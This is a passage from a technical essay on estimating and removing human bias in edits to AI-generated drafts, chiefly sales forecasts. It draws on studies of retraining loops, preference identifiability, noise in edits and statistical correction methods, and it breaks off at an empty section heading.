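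Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* how this can go wrong. When people choose from a large number of outputs, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(τ · reward), where τ measures how consistently people choose the output they prefer, then rescales the probabilities. The factor is the same every round, so a small advantage compounds. If the preference for length in the email example worked this way, the average email would grow from 100 words to 108, 116 and then 124. With a fixed set of possible outputs, one that starts with a large enough advantage eventually crowds out all the others.

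In this model, people's preferences also drift toward what they see, which reinforces the winner. Mixing in enough fixed reference data every round gives the system a single stable end point instead. Unlike people who only select drafts, editors with a target length start shortening drafts that exceed it.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when outputs are accepted or rejected rather than edited. A "verifier", which can be a person or a program, discards implausible outputs before each round of retraining. For linear regression, the paper proves that the model converges to what the verifier treats as correct, even if it is wrong. With a biased verifier, early rounds can still improve the model because filtering removes noise, but the gains later stop or reverse. A stricter verifier with the same bias makes the model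 converge to the same wrong answer faster. The paper's experiments used automatic verifiers. On images of handwritten digits, weak verifiers made progress stop early or even reverse.

The best evidence on human corrections comes from *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024). In its theory, a model trained to copy the answers people submit after seeing its suggestions will improve if those answers are better than the suggestions and deteriorate if they are worse. The model stops changing when the two are equally good, which can happen well below the best possible quality.

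In one experiment, 1,408 people packed a virtual knapsack with the most valuable items they could fit under a weight limit. They received suggestions from one of six models, whose average suggestion was worth between 72% and 92% of the best possible value, depending on the model. With the worst model, people submitted solutions worth 89.4%, much better than the suggestions but slightly below the 90.9% that others achieved without help. With the best model, people reached 92.6%, which was not significantly better than its suggestions.

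The researchers conclude that repeated retraining would settle at around 92% of the possible value. People still changed the suggestions at that point, but the good and bad changes roughly cancelled out. Some people submitted solutions worse than the suggestion even though the screen showed the value of both. A company that measured its model only against people's answers would find no error, although about 8% of the possible value was missing. Bonuses for better solutions made no significant difference in a test without suggestions.

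Sühr and colleagues did not run the retraining loop. They trained the six models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers, and their prediction assumes that each new model would copy people perfectly. A real model could make different mistakes from the ones they tested, and people might respond differently to those.

For *ImageInWords* (2024), people corrected a model's descriptions of images, and the team retrained the model on the results so that it would write better first drafts. The team recommends tracking how much time people spend on corrections and how much text they change. Both should fall as the drafts improve, but they would also fall if people trusted the drafts more and checked them less. The team also suggests having people write some descriptions without a draft, to see how much the drafts influence what people write.

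The table shows what each study can tell us about retraining on edits.

| Study | Feedback | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Ratings, imitated by an automatic reward | One training process, then tests with people |
| Wei and colleagues | Choices among outputs, in a mathematical model | Many rounds |
| Yi and colleagues | Acceptance or rejection by a program | Up to 60 rounds |
| Sühr and colleagues | People's corrections | Predicted but not carried out |
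| *ImageInWords* | People's edits | Carried out, but not as a test of what the model learns from biased edits |

These predictions are less certain if people's habits change between rounds. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to correct labels that an AI had assigned to tables of emissions data. People with a more negative view of AI made more unnecessary corrections, and those with a more positive view left more errors in place. The accuracy of the first three examples did not affect how people handled the next seven, so they didn't seem to relax after seeing good suggestions, at least in such a short session. But if sceptics stop using a product and enthusiasts stay, the edits will change even if each person edits as before, and the model will move toward a different end point.

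## Can bias be told apart from knowledge, preference and noise?

Suppose an editor consistently cuts an assistant's 150-word emails to about 100 words. The editor may simply want short emails, or may want emails that answer every question but wrongly believe that recipients stop reading after 100 words. A model should learn the cuts in the first case but not in the second. The drafts and edited versions are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help distinguish the two.

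Numeric edits have the same problem. If a planner changes a forecast to 140, the correct value could be 140 with no bias, 125 with a bias of 15, or 117 with a bias of 23. Edits alone are consistent with all three. We need either assumptions about the editor or information from outside the edits to separate bias from knowledge, preference and noise.

### Why doesn't behaviour reveal what people want?

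Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. More data can't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

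The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For the email editor, they would be:

- The editor wants nothing and cuts by reflex.
- The editor wants exactly these cuts and makes them perfectly.
- The editor wants to avoid exactly these cuts and always does the opposite of what they want.

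Each explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation. An editor who tries to write clear emails and succeeds therefore looks the same as one who tries to write unclear emails and always fails.

The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is less secure than the rest of the argument. It rests on informal arguments, such as how much information it takes to describe human biases, and the paper calls it a conjecture. The simplest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might contain the person's real goals. Even then, the explanation with those goals reversed would be only slightly longer, which is a weak basis for choosing between opposites.

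Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they pursue it, and that we can't get these assumptions from observation. People make such assumptions whenever they say that a colleague cut too much from a draft.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for software that watches a user choose repeatedly between options. If one option succeeds 80% of the time but the user overlooks a quarter of its successes, the user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60% of the time. In simulations, statistical classifiers given only the choices identified the biased users with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

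### Which assumptions are enough?

These results apply to an observer who assumes very little. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well an observer can infer rewards with modest assumptions. They simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence moving through small mazes toward rewards, then used a neural network to infer the rewards from the agents' behaviour. The table shows the share of the possible reward someone could collect by relying on the network's inferences, averaged over 12 kinds of agent.

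| What the network assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent favours better actions but makes random errors | 79.7% |
| The agent has unknown biases, and the rewards in 7,000 other mazes are known | 89.5% |
| The agent has unknown biases but plans fairly well | 86.4% |
| The agent has unknown biases and may plan in any way | 2.6% |

The last row is close to the situation Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Assuming the agent was fairly competent, or knowing the right answer in some cases, was enough to avoid that situation. Both methods also assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar mazes.

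However, learning the biases reduced the reward recovered when agents planned perfectly. For these agents, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two successful methods in the table recovered about 87%. The agents were simulated, and Shah and colleagues warn that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

The mazes with known rewards correspond to a reference set, a sample of cases whose correct value we know independently of the edits. If editors treat similar drafts alike, we can use their errors on the reference set to interpret their other edits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that watching people in several environments can also narrow down what they want. But this may not help if we don't know how well they pursue it.

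Bias is often easier to identify when the goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a known goal makes people's beliefs easier to infer, for example when a player serving in a game wants to win it. A company can fix the goal by defining a forecast as expected sales, so that a planner's wish for extra stock no longer counts as a reason to raise it. For emails, a company could decide which questions recipients must be able to answer, then test whether they can answer them from the long and short versions. The test can show whether the cuts removed something important, but only after the company has decided what is important.

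Another approach is to assume that certain facts don't affect what a person wants. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studies judges in New York City who decided whether to release defendants before trial. If every fact about a defendant could affect a judge's preferences, any pattern of decisions would fit some preference. Rambachan therefore assumes that some facts, such as a history of missed hearings, matter to judges only as evidence of risk.

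Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants of whom 30% fail to return to court, but detains another group of whom at most 20% would have failed to return. If the groups differ only in facts that don't affect the judge's preferences, neither a preference nor private information can justify the choice. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges studied made systematic mistakes in predicting who would return. Similarly, suppose a planner adds more stock for whichever of two equally profitable products sold well last month. If that product doesn't go on to sell more than the other, a preference for full shelves can't explain the difference in stock.

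### How can an unbiased editor seem to overshoot?

Even when we know the correct values, noise can look like bias. Suppose a model forecasts 100 units for every product, and the correction each product needs is equally likely to be −20, 0 or +20. A planner knows the correction each product needs but adds a random error, which is equally likely to be any of the same three values. The table shows the resulting edits.

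| Needed correction | Error of −20 | No error | Error of +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| 0 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
| +20 | 0 | +20 | +40 |

The edits in each row average to the correction needed, so the planner is unbiased. But the only edit of +40 is made to a product that needs +20, and the two edits of +20 are made to products that need 0 and +20, an average of +10. Edits of any given size are twice the average correction those products need.

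In general, if an edit is the needed correction plus independent noise, and both average zero, then

E[t − s | edit] = λ · edit

λ = var(t − s) / (var(t − s) + var(noise))

This is exact for normal distributions and for the table, and otherwise gives the best straight-line estimate. λ is the k in the earlier formula for E[t | s, h], with an average bias of zero. Here the two variances are equal, so λ is 0.5. Large edits are too large on average because of a selection effect called regression to the mean.

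In this example, regressing the correct value on the edit gives a slope of 0.5. A developer needs this slope to improve the forecast, because it shows what sales to expect after an edit of a given size. Regressing the edit on the needed correction gives a slope of 1, which describes how the planner tends to respond to a draft that is wrong by a given amount. Neither slope can replace the other, as the following made-up planners show.

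| Planner | Edit per unit of needed correction | Needed correction per unit of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the full correction but adds noise | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes every correction twice as large as needed | 2 | 0.5 |
| Makes half of every correction | 0.5 | 2 |
| Knows about half of what will change sales and responds correctly | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knows about half of what will change sales and responds twice as strongly as it justifies | 1 | 0.5 |

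"Half" of what will change sales means half the variance in the needed correction. The fourth planner seems to under-edit when measured by the first slope, but nobody with the same knowledge could have done better. Economists who study revisions to official statistics make a related distinction. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (2018) separates "noise" in early estimates, which is unrelated to the true value and makes later revisions predictable, from "news", which reflects information that arrived later.

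The first and last planners have identical slopes, so even unlimited data on outcomes wouldn't distinguish them by this method. We could distinguish them by asking both to edit the same drafts again after they have forgotten their first answers. The noisy planner's two sets of edits would have a correlation of 0.5, while the other planner would repeat every edit exactly. This matters because averaging several edits would help only with the noisy planner.

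Economists often run a third regression, of the remaining error, t − h, on the size of a revision. Its slope is λ − 1, or −0.5 for the noisy planner, and researchers commonly read a negative slope as overreaction. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) finds that the relationship is strongly non-linear in forecasts of companies' revenue. The forecasters were revising earlier forecasts, not editing a computer's draft, but the result suggests that a single λ may not suit both small and large edits, and that developers may need to fit a curve instead.

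### What do unedited drafts tell us?

In the table of nine cases, the noisy planner leaves three drafts unchanged, and only one of those drafts is right. In practice, people also leave drafts unchanged because they never looked at them, and the British retailer's four forecasters must often have done this.

Leaving unedited drafts out of the analysis can also make an unbiased planner look biased. When the needed correction is +20, the noisy planner's edits are 0, +20 and +40, which average +20. If an analyst discards the unedited draft, the average rises to +30, and the planner appears to overshoot by half. Regressing the correct value on the edit avoids this particular distortion because it compares cases with the same edit.

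A correction learned from past edits can still be wrong if people choose which drafts to edit for reasons that are missing from the data. Suppose planners edit a forecast only when a shop calls with news, and sales after an edit of +40 average 30 units above the draft. If the company then tells planners to edit every forecast, most edits will have no news behind them, and sales after an edit of +40 might average only 5 units above the draft. A correction learned from the old edits would make the new forecasts much too high. Likewise, if the drafts that planners edited were 15 units too low on average, a model trained only on those edits could raise forecasts for other products that needed no change.

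Sometimes we can't observe the outcome for the unselected cases. Courts learn whether released defendants return, but not whether detained ones would have. Rambachan partly solves this by using the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. Defendants whom one judge detains resemble some whom a more lenient judge releases, so the lenient judge's cases limit what the missing outcomes could be. Companies could similarly assign drafts to editors at random. Each editor's drafts would then be equally good on average, so if one editor changed far more drafts than another, the difference must come from the editors.

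Forecasting has an advantage here because sales are recorded whether or not anyone edits the forecast. But the forecast can affect those sales. If a shop stocks 100 units because the forecast was 100, it will sell only 100 even if customers wanted 130, and the forecast will look accurate.

A reference set should therefore be a random sample of all drafts, including unedited ones. An analyst can include extra examples of rare large edits, provided the analysis gives each one less weight to compensate. If the errors in edited forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 units, 64 cases are enough to estimate the average bias with a standard error of 2.5 units. Estimating it that precisely for each of six groups (small, medium and large edits in both directions) would take 384 cases.

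### Which data reveal which errors?

Developers can obtain correct values, or partial substitutes for them, in several ways.

| Design | What it reveals | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Edits that were too large, too small or in the wrong direction | Low, but results may take months | The forecast didn't affect the outcome |
| Independent answers, written without the draft | Errors that people make because of the draft | A complete answer for every case | The writers don't share the editors' biases |
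| Second editors | Noise and individual habits | Another edit for every case | The editors work separately with the same information |
| Planted errors | Which kinds of error people miss | Preparing the errors and removing those that survive | Planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones |
| Random changes to the draft | How much the draft influences the edited version | Some people receive worse drafts | People treat the changed drafts like any others |

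Later outcomes can also show where people have useful knowledge. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, describe a field experiment in which merchants changed the advice of a central planning system. Their changes reduced profit overall but increased it for growing products with little sales history, a gain that an average over all products would have hidden. The merchants probably knew things about these products that the system couldn't learn from its data.

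Independent answers and second editors are less reliable sources of correct values because people can share a bias. In Sarti and colleagues' study, for example, the unassisted translators all missed the same wrong acronyms. For text, someone must also judge whether two answers differ because one is wrong or because there is more than one good way to write the sentence.

Developers can measure how often people miss errors by planting some in the drafts. To measure how often people make needless changes, they also need passages that experts have confirmed are correct. Annotator models use these two probabilities to estimate which words in a draft were wrong.

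A test of this kind may also detect only the bias it was designed for. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with confirmation bias, who tend to see an option's failures as successes once they believe in it. The researchers made an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while biased users kept choosing it, and after 16 failures an observer could tell the two apart about 95% of the time. But the test doesn't work for users who overlook a quarter of successes, because an option that always fails gives them no successes to overlook. The researchers also warn that 16 forced failures would be too disruptive in real products, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. Planted errors need similar care, especially in medical notes, where an error that nobody catches could harm a patient.

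We can measure a draft's influence on the edited version by changing the draft at random, even if nobody knows the correct value. Suppose planners edit a forecast to 112 on average when the draft is 100, and to 128 when the draft for the same product is 140. Raising the draft by 40 units raised the edited version by 16, so the draft's influence is 0.4. This isn't necessarily a bias, because drafts usually contain useful information and sensible planners give them some weight. We also need outcomes to tell whether 0.4 is too much.

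### What happened when staff saw the wrong scores?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a natural experiment of this kind. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more. The county later discovered that the tool had shown some wrong scores because it had sometimes miscalculated its inputs, often by treating existing records as zeros.

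De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores the workers saw. Most of the displayed scores were the same or close, but the wrong ones allow two comparisons. If the workers relied only on the tool, families with the same displayed score should have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score. Among families with the same correct score, the displayed score should have made no difference if the workers ignored the tool.

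The workers did not follow the tool blindly. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Among families who belonged in the group that needed a supervisor's approval, they investigated about the same share whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families that the tool placed in the approval group, and 57% of those it placed there by mistake. Below the highest range of scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. This could reflect a bias toward caution, or underestimates could have been easier to spot because workers still had access to the records that the tool had read as zeros.

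The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a decision that matches it may still be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked what happened after the investigations. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, and for 15% of the others. This suggests the call workers had real knowledge of the risk, although nobody knows what investigations of the families they screened out would have found.

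The fault was also not random. It could turn a record into a zero only if the family had a record, so the affected families probably differed from the others. The workers had made these decisions before the tool existed, which might have helped them notice its mistakes. Staff who had always used the tool might do worse.

Other evidence is less encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly too low but discount those that were too high. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight such policies require. The Allegheny workers may have done better because they could check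 the tool against the original records and the call itself.

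## How can the bias in numerical corrections be estimated and removed?

A developer with records of past drafts, edits and sales can estimate planners' bias by fitting a regression that predicts sales from the draft and the edit. If sales average 117 when planners change a draft of 100 to 140, 117 should replace 140, both as a forecast and as a training target. The simplest method shrinks every edit by the same proportion. Others let the correction depend on the edit's direction, its size or who made it.

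### Halving every edit

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined simple statistical models with managers' judgments in five business forecasting situations. The combination always beat both the model and the manager. Its R² (the share of variation explained) averaged 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two. They also assessed a rule that needs no fitting, "50% model + 50% manager". For the planner's edit, this rule gives (100 + 140)/2 = 120.

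The rule suits managers who make their forecasts independently. A planner who edits a draft has already seen it, and Fildes and colleagues point out that averaging the draft and the edited version then halves the edit. This helps if planners tend to change forecasts by twice as much as they should. If the draft has anchored them and their edits are already too small, halving the edits makes the forecast worse.

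Halving also gives every judgment the same weight, however sure the person was. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) weights judgments by confidence instead. In a neuroscience forecasting task, combining people's judgments with those of LLMs consistently improved team performance, even when the people were worse than the LLMs.

### Separate weights for upward and downward edits

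The next step is to estimate the weights from past data:

estimated sales = a × draft + b × edit

Fildes and colleagues fitted the weights a and b separately for upward and downward edits. If the edited forecasts were as good as possible, both weights would be 1. The last two columns show the results of applying the fitted weights to a draft forecast of 100.

| Edits | Weight on draft (a) | Weight on edit (b) | Edited version | Estimated sales |
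|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 0.987 | 0.450 | 140 | 116.7 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 0.995 | 0.989 | 60 | 59.9 |
| Retailer, upward | 0.864 | 0.272 | 140 | 97.3 |
| Retailer, downward | 0.913 | 0.622 | 60 | 66.4 |

The manufacturers' downward edits need almost no correction, while their upward edits should get a weight of only 0.450. This low weight doesn't prove that planners exaggerate, since random noise in their edits would also lower it, but the best forecast is the same either way.

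When the retailer's planners raised a forecast from 100 to 140, the best estimate of sales was slightly below the original 100. The drafts they chose to raise were already too high on average, so an upward edit had to exceed 50 units before it predicted sales above the draft. Many of the planners' numbers were stock levels rather than sales forecasts. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, suggests first using past data to turn such a number into a sales forecast, then calculating the best stock level from that forecast. A trial on a manufacturer's monthly decisions suggested that the gains could be substantial.

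### Do the corrections work on later data?

Fildes and colleagues fitted their models to about the first 80% of each company's data and tested them on the rest. This is a harder test than using a random sample, because the relationship between edits and sales can change over time. The table shows average percentage errors on the later data. The errors in the last column come from separate fits, not from the weights above.

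| Edits | Draft | Edited version | Halved edit | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving did a lot of damage to the manufacturers' downward edits, which often repaired extreme errors. Suppose the software forecasts 400 units, a planner lowers this to 120, and customers buy 100. Halving the edit brings the forecast back up to 260, and the error rises from 20% to 160%. (Halving did reduce the median error for these edits, from 18.3% to 16.9%, but only because of one of the three companies.)

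Fitted weights gave more accurate forecasts than the edited versions in all four groups, but for the manufacturers' upward edits they were only as accurate as the untouched drafts. By median error, however, shrinking the upward edits was better than leaving them out. The median error was 21.0% for the drafts, 21.7% for the edited versions, 18.9% with fitted weights and 18.1% with halving.

It is unclear how much better fitting is than halving for these upward edits. The table shows a gain of 5.2 percentage points, but when Fildes and colleagues tested the weights of 0.987 and 0.450, the gain was only 1.0 point (38.3% against 39.3%). The small gain isn't surprising, because 0.450 is close to a half. For the manufacturers' downward edits, both sets of results favour fitted weights by more than 12 points. A manufacturer with little data might therefore do fairly well by halving upward edits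 and leaving downward ones alone.

Adding more variables sometimes increased the error on later data. For the retailer's upward edits, a model that also used the previous week's sales and error cut the average error from 38.1% to 27.8% on the data used for fitting, but raised it from 30.3% to 35.7% on later data. For downward edits, the same additions reduced the error on later data from 24.4% to 21.6%. Fildes and colleagues also tried models that depended on the size of the edit, but a single model for all sizes worked best.

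A test of banning small edits, which cancelled the smaller half, raised the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward edits and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Many small downward edits had been in the right direction but not large enough.

### Curved corrections

A fixed weight implies that an edit of 80 units is wrong by twice as much as an edit of 40. Davydenko and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the bias vary nonlinearly with the size of the edit.

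A single product rarely has enough history to show a pattern, so they pooled all products, dividing each edit and error by the drafts' average error for that product. If the drafts usually miss by 10 units, an edit of 40 becomes 4. If they usually miss by 80, it becomes 0.5. Fildes and colleagues had instead divided by the standard deviation of sales, which keeps growing for a product whose sales follow a trend.

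Davydenko and colleagues then estimated the curve in two ways. Local smoothing predicts the bias of an edit from past edits, giving the most weight to those of similar size. It assumes little about the curve's shape, but needs plenty of data at every size. The other method fits a power function separately in each direction:

bias = β × aᵞ

where a is the size of the scaled edit, and β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. If γ is 1, the bias is a fixed share of the edit. If γ is more than 1, the bias grows faster than the edit and would eventually exceed it. The data showed no sign of this, so the paper proposes a version with a limit:

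bias = a × βaᵞ / (1 + βaᵞ)

The fraction is the share of the edit to remove. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the corrected forecast lies between the draft and the edited version. The following made-up example assumes a draft of 100, β = 0.3, γ = 1 and drafts that miss by 20 units on average.

| Edit | Scaled edit | Share removed | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.5 | 13% | 108.7 |
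| +40 | 2 | 38% | 125.0 |
| +100 | 5 | 60% | 140.0 |

With γ above 1, extreme edits count for almost nothing, so a planner who types 1,400 instead of 140 does little harm.

The limit makes sense if planners usually know which way to move the forecast. The British retailer's planners often didn't know this when they raised a forecast. For an edit from 100 to 140, the estimate was 97.3, but the limit would have kept the corrected forecast from going below 100. A developer should therefore check the data before imposing the limit.

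Davydenko and colleagues fitted both curves to about 80% of the data from their second company and tested them on the rest. They don't say whether the test cases were the most recent ones.

| Measure | Draft | Edited version | Power function | Local smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scaled error | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Average percentage error | 25.96% | 25.64% | 22.57% | 22.22% |
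| Median percentage error | 17.88% | 16.01% | 14.86% | 14.44% |

On average, the edited forecasts were barely better than the drafts, but the forecasts corrected for the planners' bias were clearly better than both. The edits were therefore worth keeping, because the planners knew something useful and their bias had hidden most of its value.

A field experiment also provides evidence against discarding edits. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that letting merchants at a spare-parts chain override the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with automation alone.

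The two curves performed almost equally well, so the simpler power function may be enough. It is less clear whether a curve is needed. Davydenko and colleagues note that a straight line fitted to the same data would be very close to the halving rule, but the paper doesn't test halving on the held-back cases.

### Machine-learning corrections

More recent methods can take account of the product, the shop and other circumstances. One approach is to decide which edits to accept. Fildes and colleagues had estimated how much this might help by cancelling a random half of the edits that went in the wrong direction. For the manufacturers' upward edits, the average error fell from 42.5% to 35.0%. But they identified these edits from the sales figures, which a company doesn't have when it makes a forecast.

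Chen, Jain and Karamshetty (2023), in *Algorithm-Human-Algorithm*, designed a classifier that makes this decision in advance. In a test on data from about 1.1 million transactions at a European retailer, it picked the best available forecast in 14% more instances than a policy of always accepting or always rejecting the edits for a given product and shop. But in the planner's case, even a perfect classifier of this kind could only choose between 100 and 140, so it would miss the 117.

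A model can avoid this problem by using the planner's judgment as one of its inputs. *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement* compares this with restricting the edits planners can make. Using judgment as an input improved accuracy in every scenario and raised profits, although it lost some of the benefit where restrictions worked well.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people only how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't have, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. To make a complete forecast, people also have to interpret the sales history, which the algorithm has already done, and they add random errors in the process. The paper proves that the narrower question leads to more accurate predictions when people make such errors, and its experiments with students and online workers support this.

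Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, ask planners for even less information. According to Walton College's *Using automation as a tool in forecasting*, in their "Human-Guided Learning" the planner only reports that an event is coming, and the algorithm estimates its effect. The planner who heard about the competitor's closure would report the closure but not the 40 units. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this method was more accurate than ordinary edits, statistically corrected edits, averaging, or using the judgment as a model input. A similar method in which planners also estimate the event's strength was about as accurate.

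These results suggest that asking planners for the underlying information, when a company can, works better than correcting their edits afterwards. But many companies already have years of edits and no record of the reasons for them. Asking planners also requires their input for every new forecast, whereas a model trained on corrected edits can produce better drafts by itself.

### Making training targets from edits

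Fildes and colleagues, and Davydenko and colleagues, corrected forecasts but didn't retrain a model on the results. Their methods suggest the following procedure for doing so.

1. Store the draft, the edited version, the editor, the model version and the eventual sales for every forecast, including unedited ones.
2. Check that the edits contain information the model lacks.
3. Using only past cases with known sales, fit the needed correction to the edit, separately for upward and downward edits. Scale the data by each product's past forecast errors.
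4. Replace each edited version with the sales that the fitted model predicts from the draft and the edit.
5. Give less weight to targets that are more uncertain.
6. Retrain the forecasting model and test it on later sales.

The first step, keeping the model's original outputs, is easy to neglect. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, studied a pharmaceutical company that had kept no record of its software's original forecasts. The forecasters often changed these before the official review meeting, so the forecasts on file already contained human judgment. The researchers had to recreate the originals with other software.

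For the second step, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* offers a test that compares cases the algorithm can't tell apart. Suppose a model receives the same inputs for 50 products and produces the same draft forecast for each, and planners raise half of the forecasts. If the products with raised forecasts don't sell more than the others, the edits contain no extra information about sales, so no correction can extract any.

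Developers could also skip the edits and train on sales. This is the obvious choice when sales figures are available and reliable, because they don't contain the planners' bias. Corrected edits are more useful when outcomes take months to arrive, or when a shop sold out and nobody knows how much customers would have bought.

Corrected edits can also be less noisy than sales. Suppose sales of products with the same model inputs have a variance of 400, and the corrected edits explain half of it. The corrected edits have the same average as sales but a variance of only 200, so the developer needs half as many cases to estimate that average equally well. This works only if the correction is right. In the earlier example where retraining pushed the model from 100 to 108.7, dividing the planners' upward edits by 1.5 and their downward edits by 0.5 would have kept it at 100.

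The fifth step can introduce a new bias. Suppose two products have the same inputs, but one needs no correction and gets a small edit, while the other needs +40 and gets a large edit. If the corrected value is three times as uncertain after the large edit, the usual statistical weighting gives the second product a ninth of the first one's weight. The model then learns an average correction of 4 instead of 20. The weights should therefore depend only on the model's inputs. For instance, a developer can give less weight to a product with erratic sales, but should not give less weight to a forecast because someone changed it a lot.

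The final test should compare the complicated correction with the old model, a model trained on the raw edits and a model trained on halved edits. If the correction can't beat halving, it isn't worth maintaining. Average percentage errors favour low forecasts, so the developer should also compare scaled errors and check upward and downward edits separately.

### Should every planner have a separate correction?

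Most planners make too few edits to estimate a reliable correction for each one, but a single correction for everyone ignores real differences between them. Fildes and colleagues tested whether the companies they studied shared the same bias and found clear evidence that they did not.

A group's average can be biased in the opposite direction from most of its members. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites research showing that individual professional economists typically overreact to news, while their consensus forecast underreacts. A developer who estimated the bias from the consensus would enlarge each economist's revisions, although most of those revisions should be reduced.

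A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that planners' weights vary around a common average, and estimates each planner's weight as

common weight + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (planner's own estimate − common weight)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true weights across planners, and σ is the standard error of this planner's own estimate. Suppose the common weight is 0.45 and τ is 0.15. A new planner's few edits suggest a weight of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.30. The model moves only a fifth of the way toward this estimate, to 0.54. If a veteran has the same estimate with a standard error of 0.05, the model moves nine tenths of the way, to about 0.86.

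The same method can pool information across products, shops or companies. Neither of the two forecasting studies used it, so its benefit for edited forecasts is untested. It should help most where planners differ a lot and many have short records.

Experience may not be a good substitute for measuring each person's bias. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) estimated one kind of bias separately for its 39 most active forecasters. Moderate bias was common and wasn't strongly related to how many predictions a person had made. The forecasts were much worse calibrated for events whose timing could vary than for events with fixed timing. Removing this difference would have improved accuracy by more than 3.5%.

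### What if the bias changes?

A correction fitted to last year's edits assumes that planners still make the same mistakes. Fildes and Goodwin followed the pharmaceutical company for 15 years and found that managers kept up the same inefficient practices for much of that period. But their accuracy data cover only 2003 and 2004, so the study can't show whether the size of the bias stayed the same.

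The review by Petropoulos and colleagues notes that feedback on the biases in several recent periods may improve people's adjustments. If such feedback reduces planners' bias, a company that keeps using its old correction would overcorrect.

*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) evaluates two simple, self-updating methods. The first subtracts the average of the most recent errors from the forecast. The second predicts each error as a fixed fraction of the previous one. If that fraction is 0.5 and the last forecast was 20 units too high, the second method lowers the next forecast by 10 units. Both methods may use only errors known when the forecaster made the correction. A planner who forecasts August sales in June, for example, can't use July's error.

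How many past errors to average depends on how quickly the bias changes. Suppose the bias grows by 1 unit a month, and a company has 25 cases a month whose random errors have a standard deviation of 20 units. A one-month average is up to date but noisy, with a typical error of 4.1 units. A twelve-month average has little noise but lags behind the current bias, so its typical error is 6.6 units. A three-month average is best in this example, with a typical error of 3.1 units.

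The second method should work best where errors persist. Fildes and colleagues found that after upward edits at the retailer, about 57% of one week's error carried over to the next, other things being equal. At the manufacturers, the previous month's error had little or no predictive value in most cases, so the method would have helped little there.

Retraining can change the bias abruptly because planners start editing different drafts. The developer can treat each model version as a group in the hierarchical model. Right after a release, the correction relies mostly on edits to earlier versions, and it shifts toward edits to the new version as they accumulate.

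### What if planners know about the correction?

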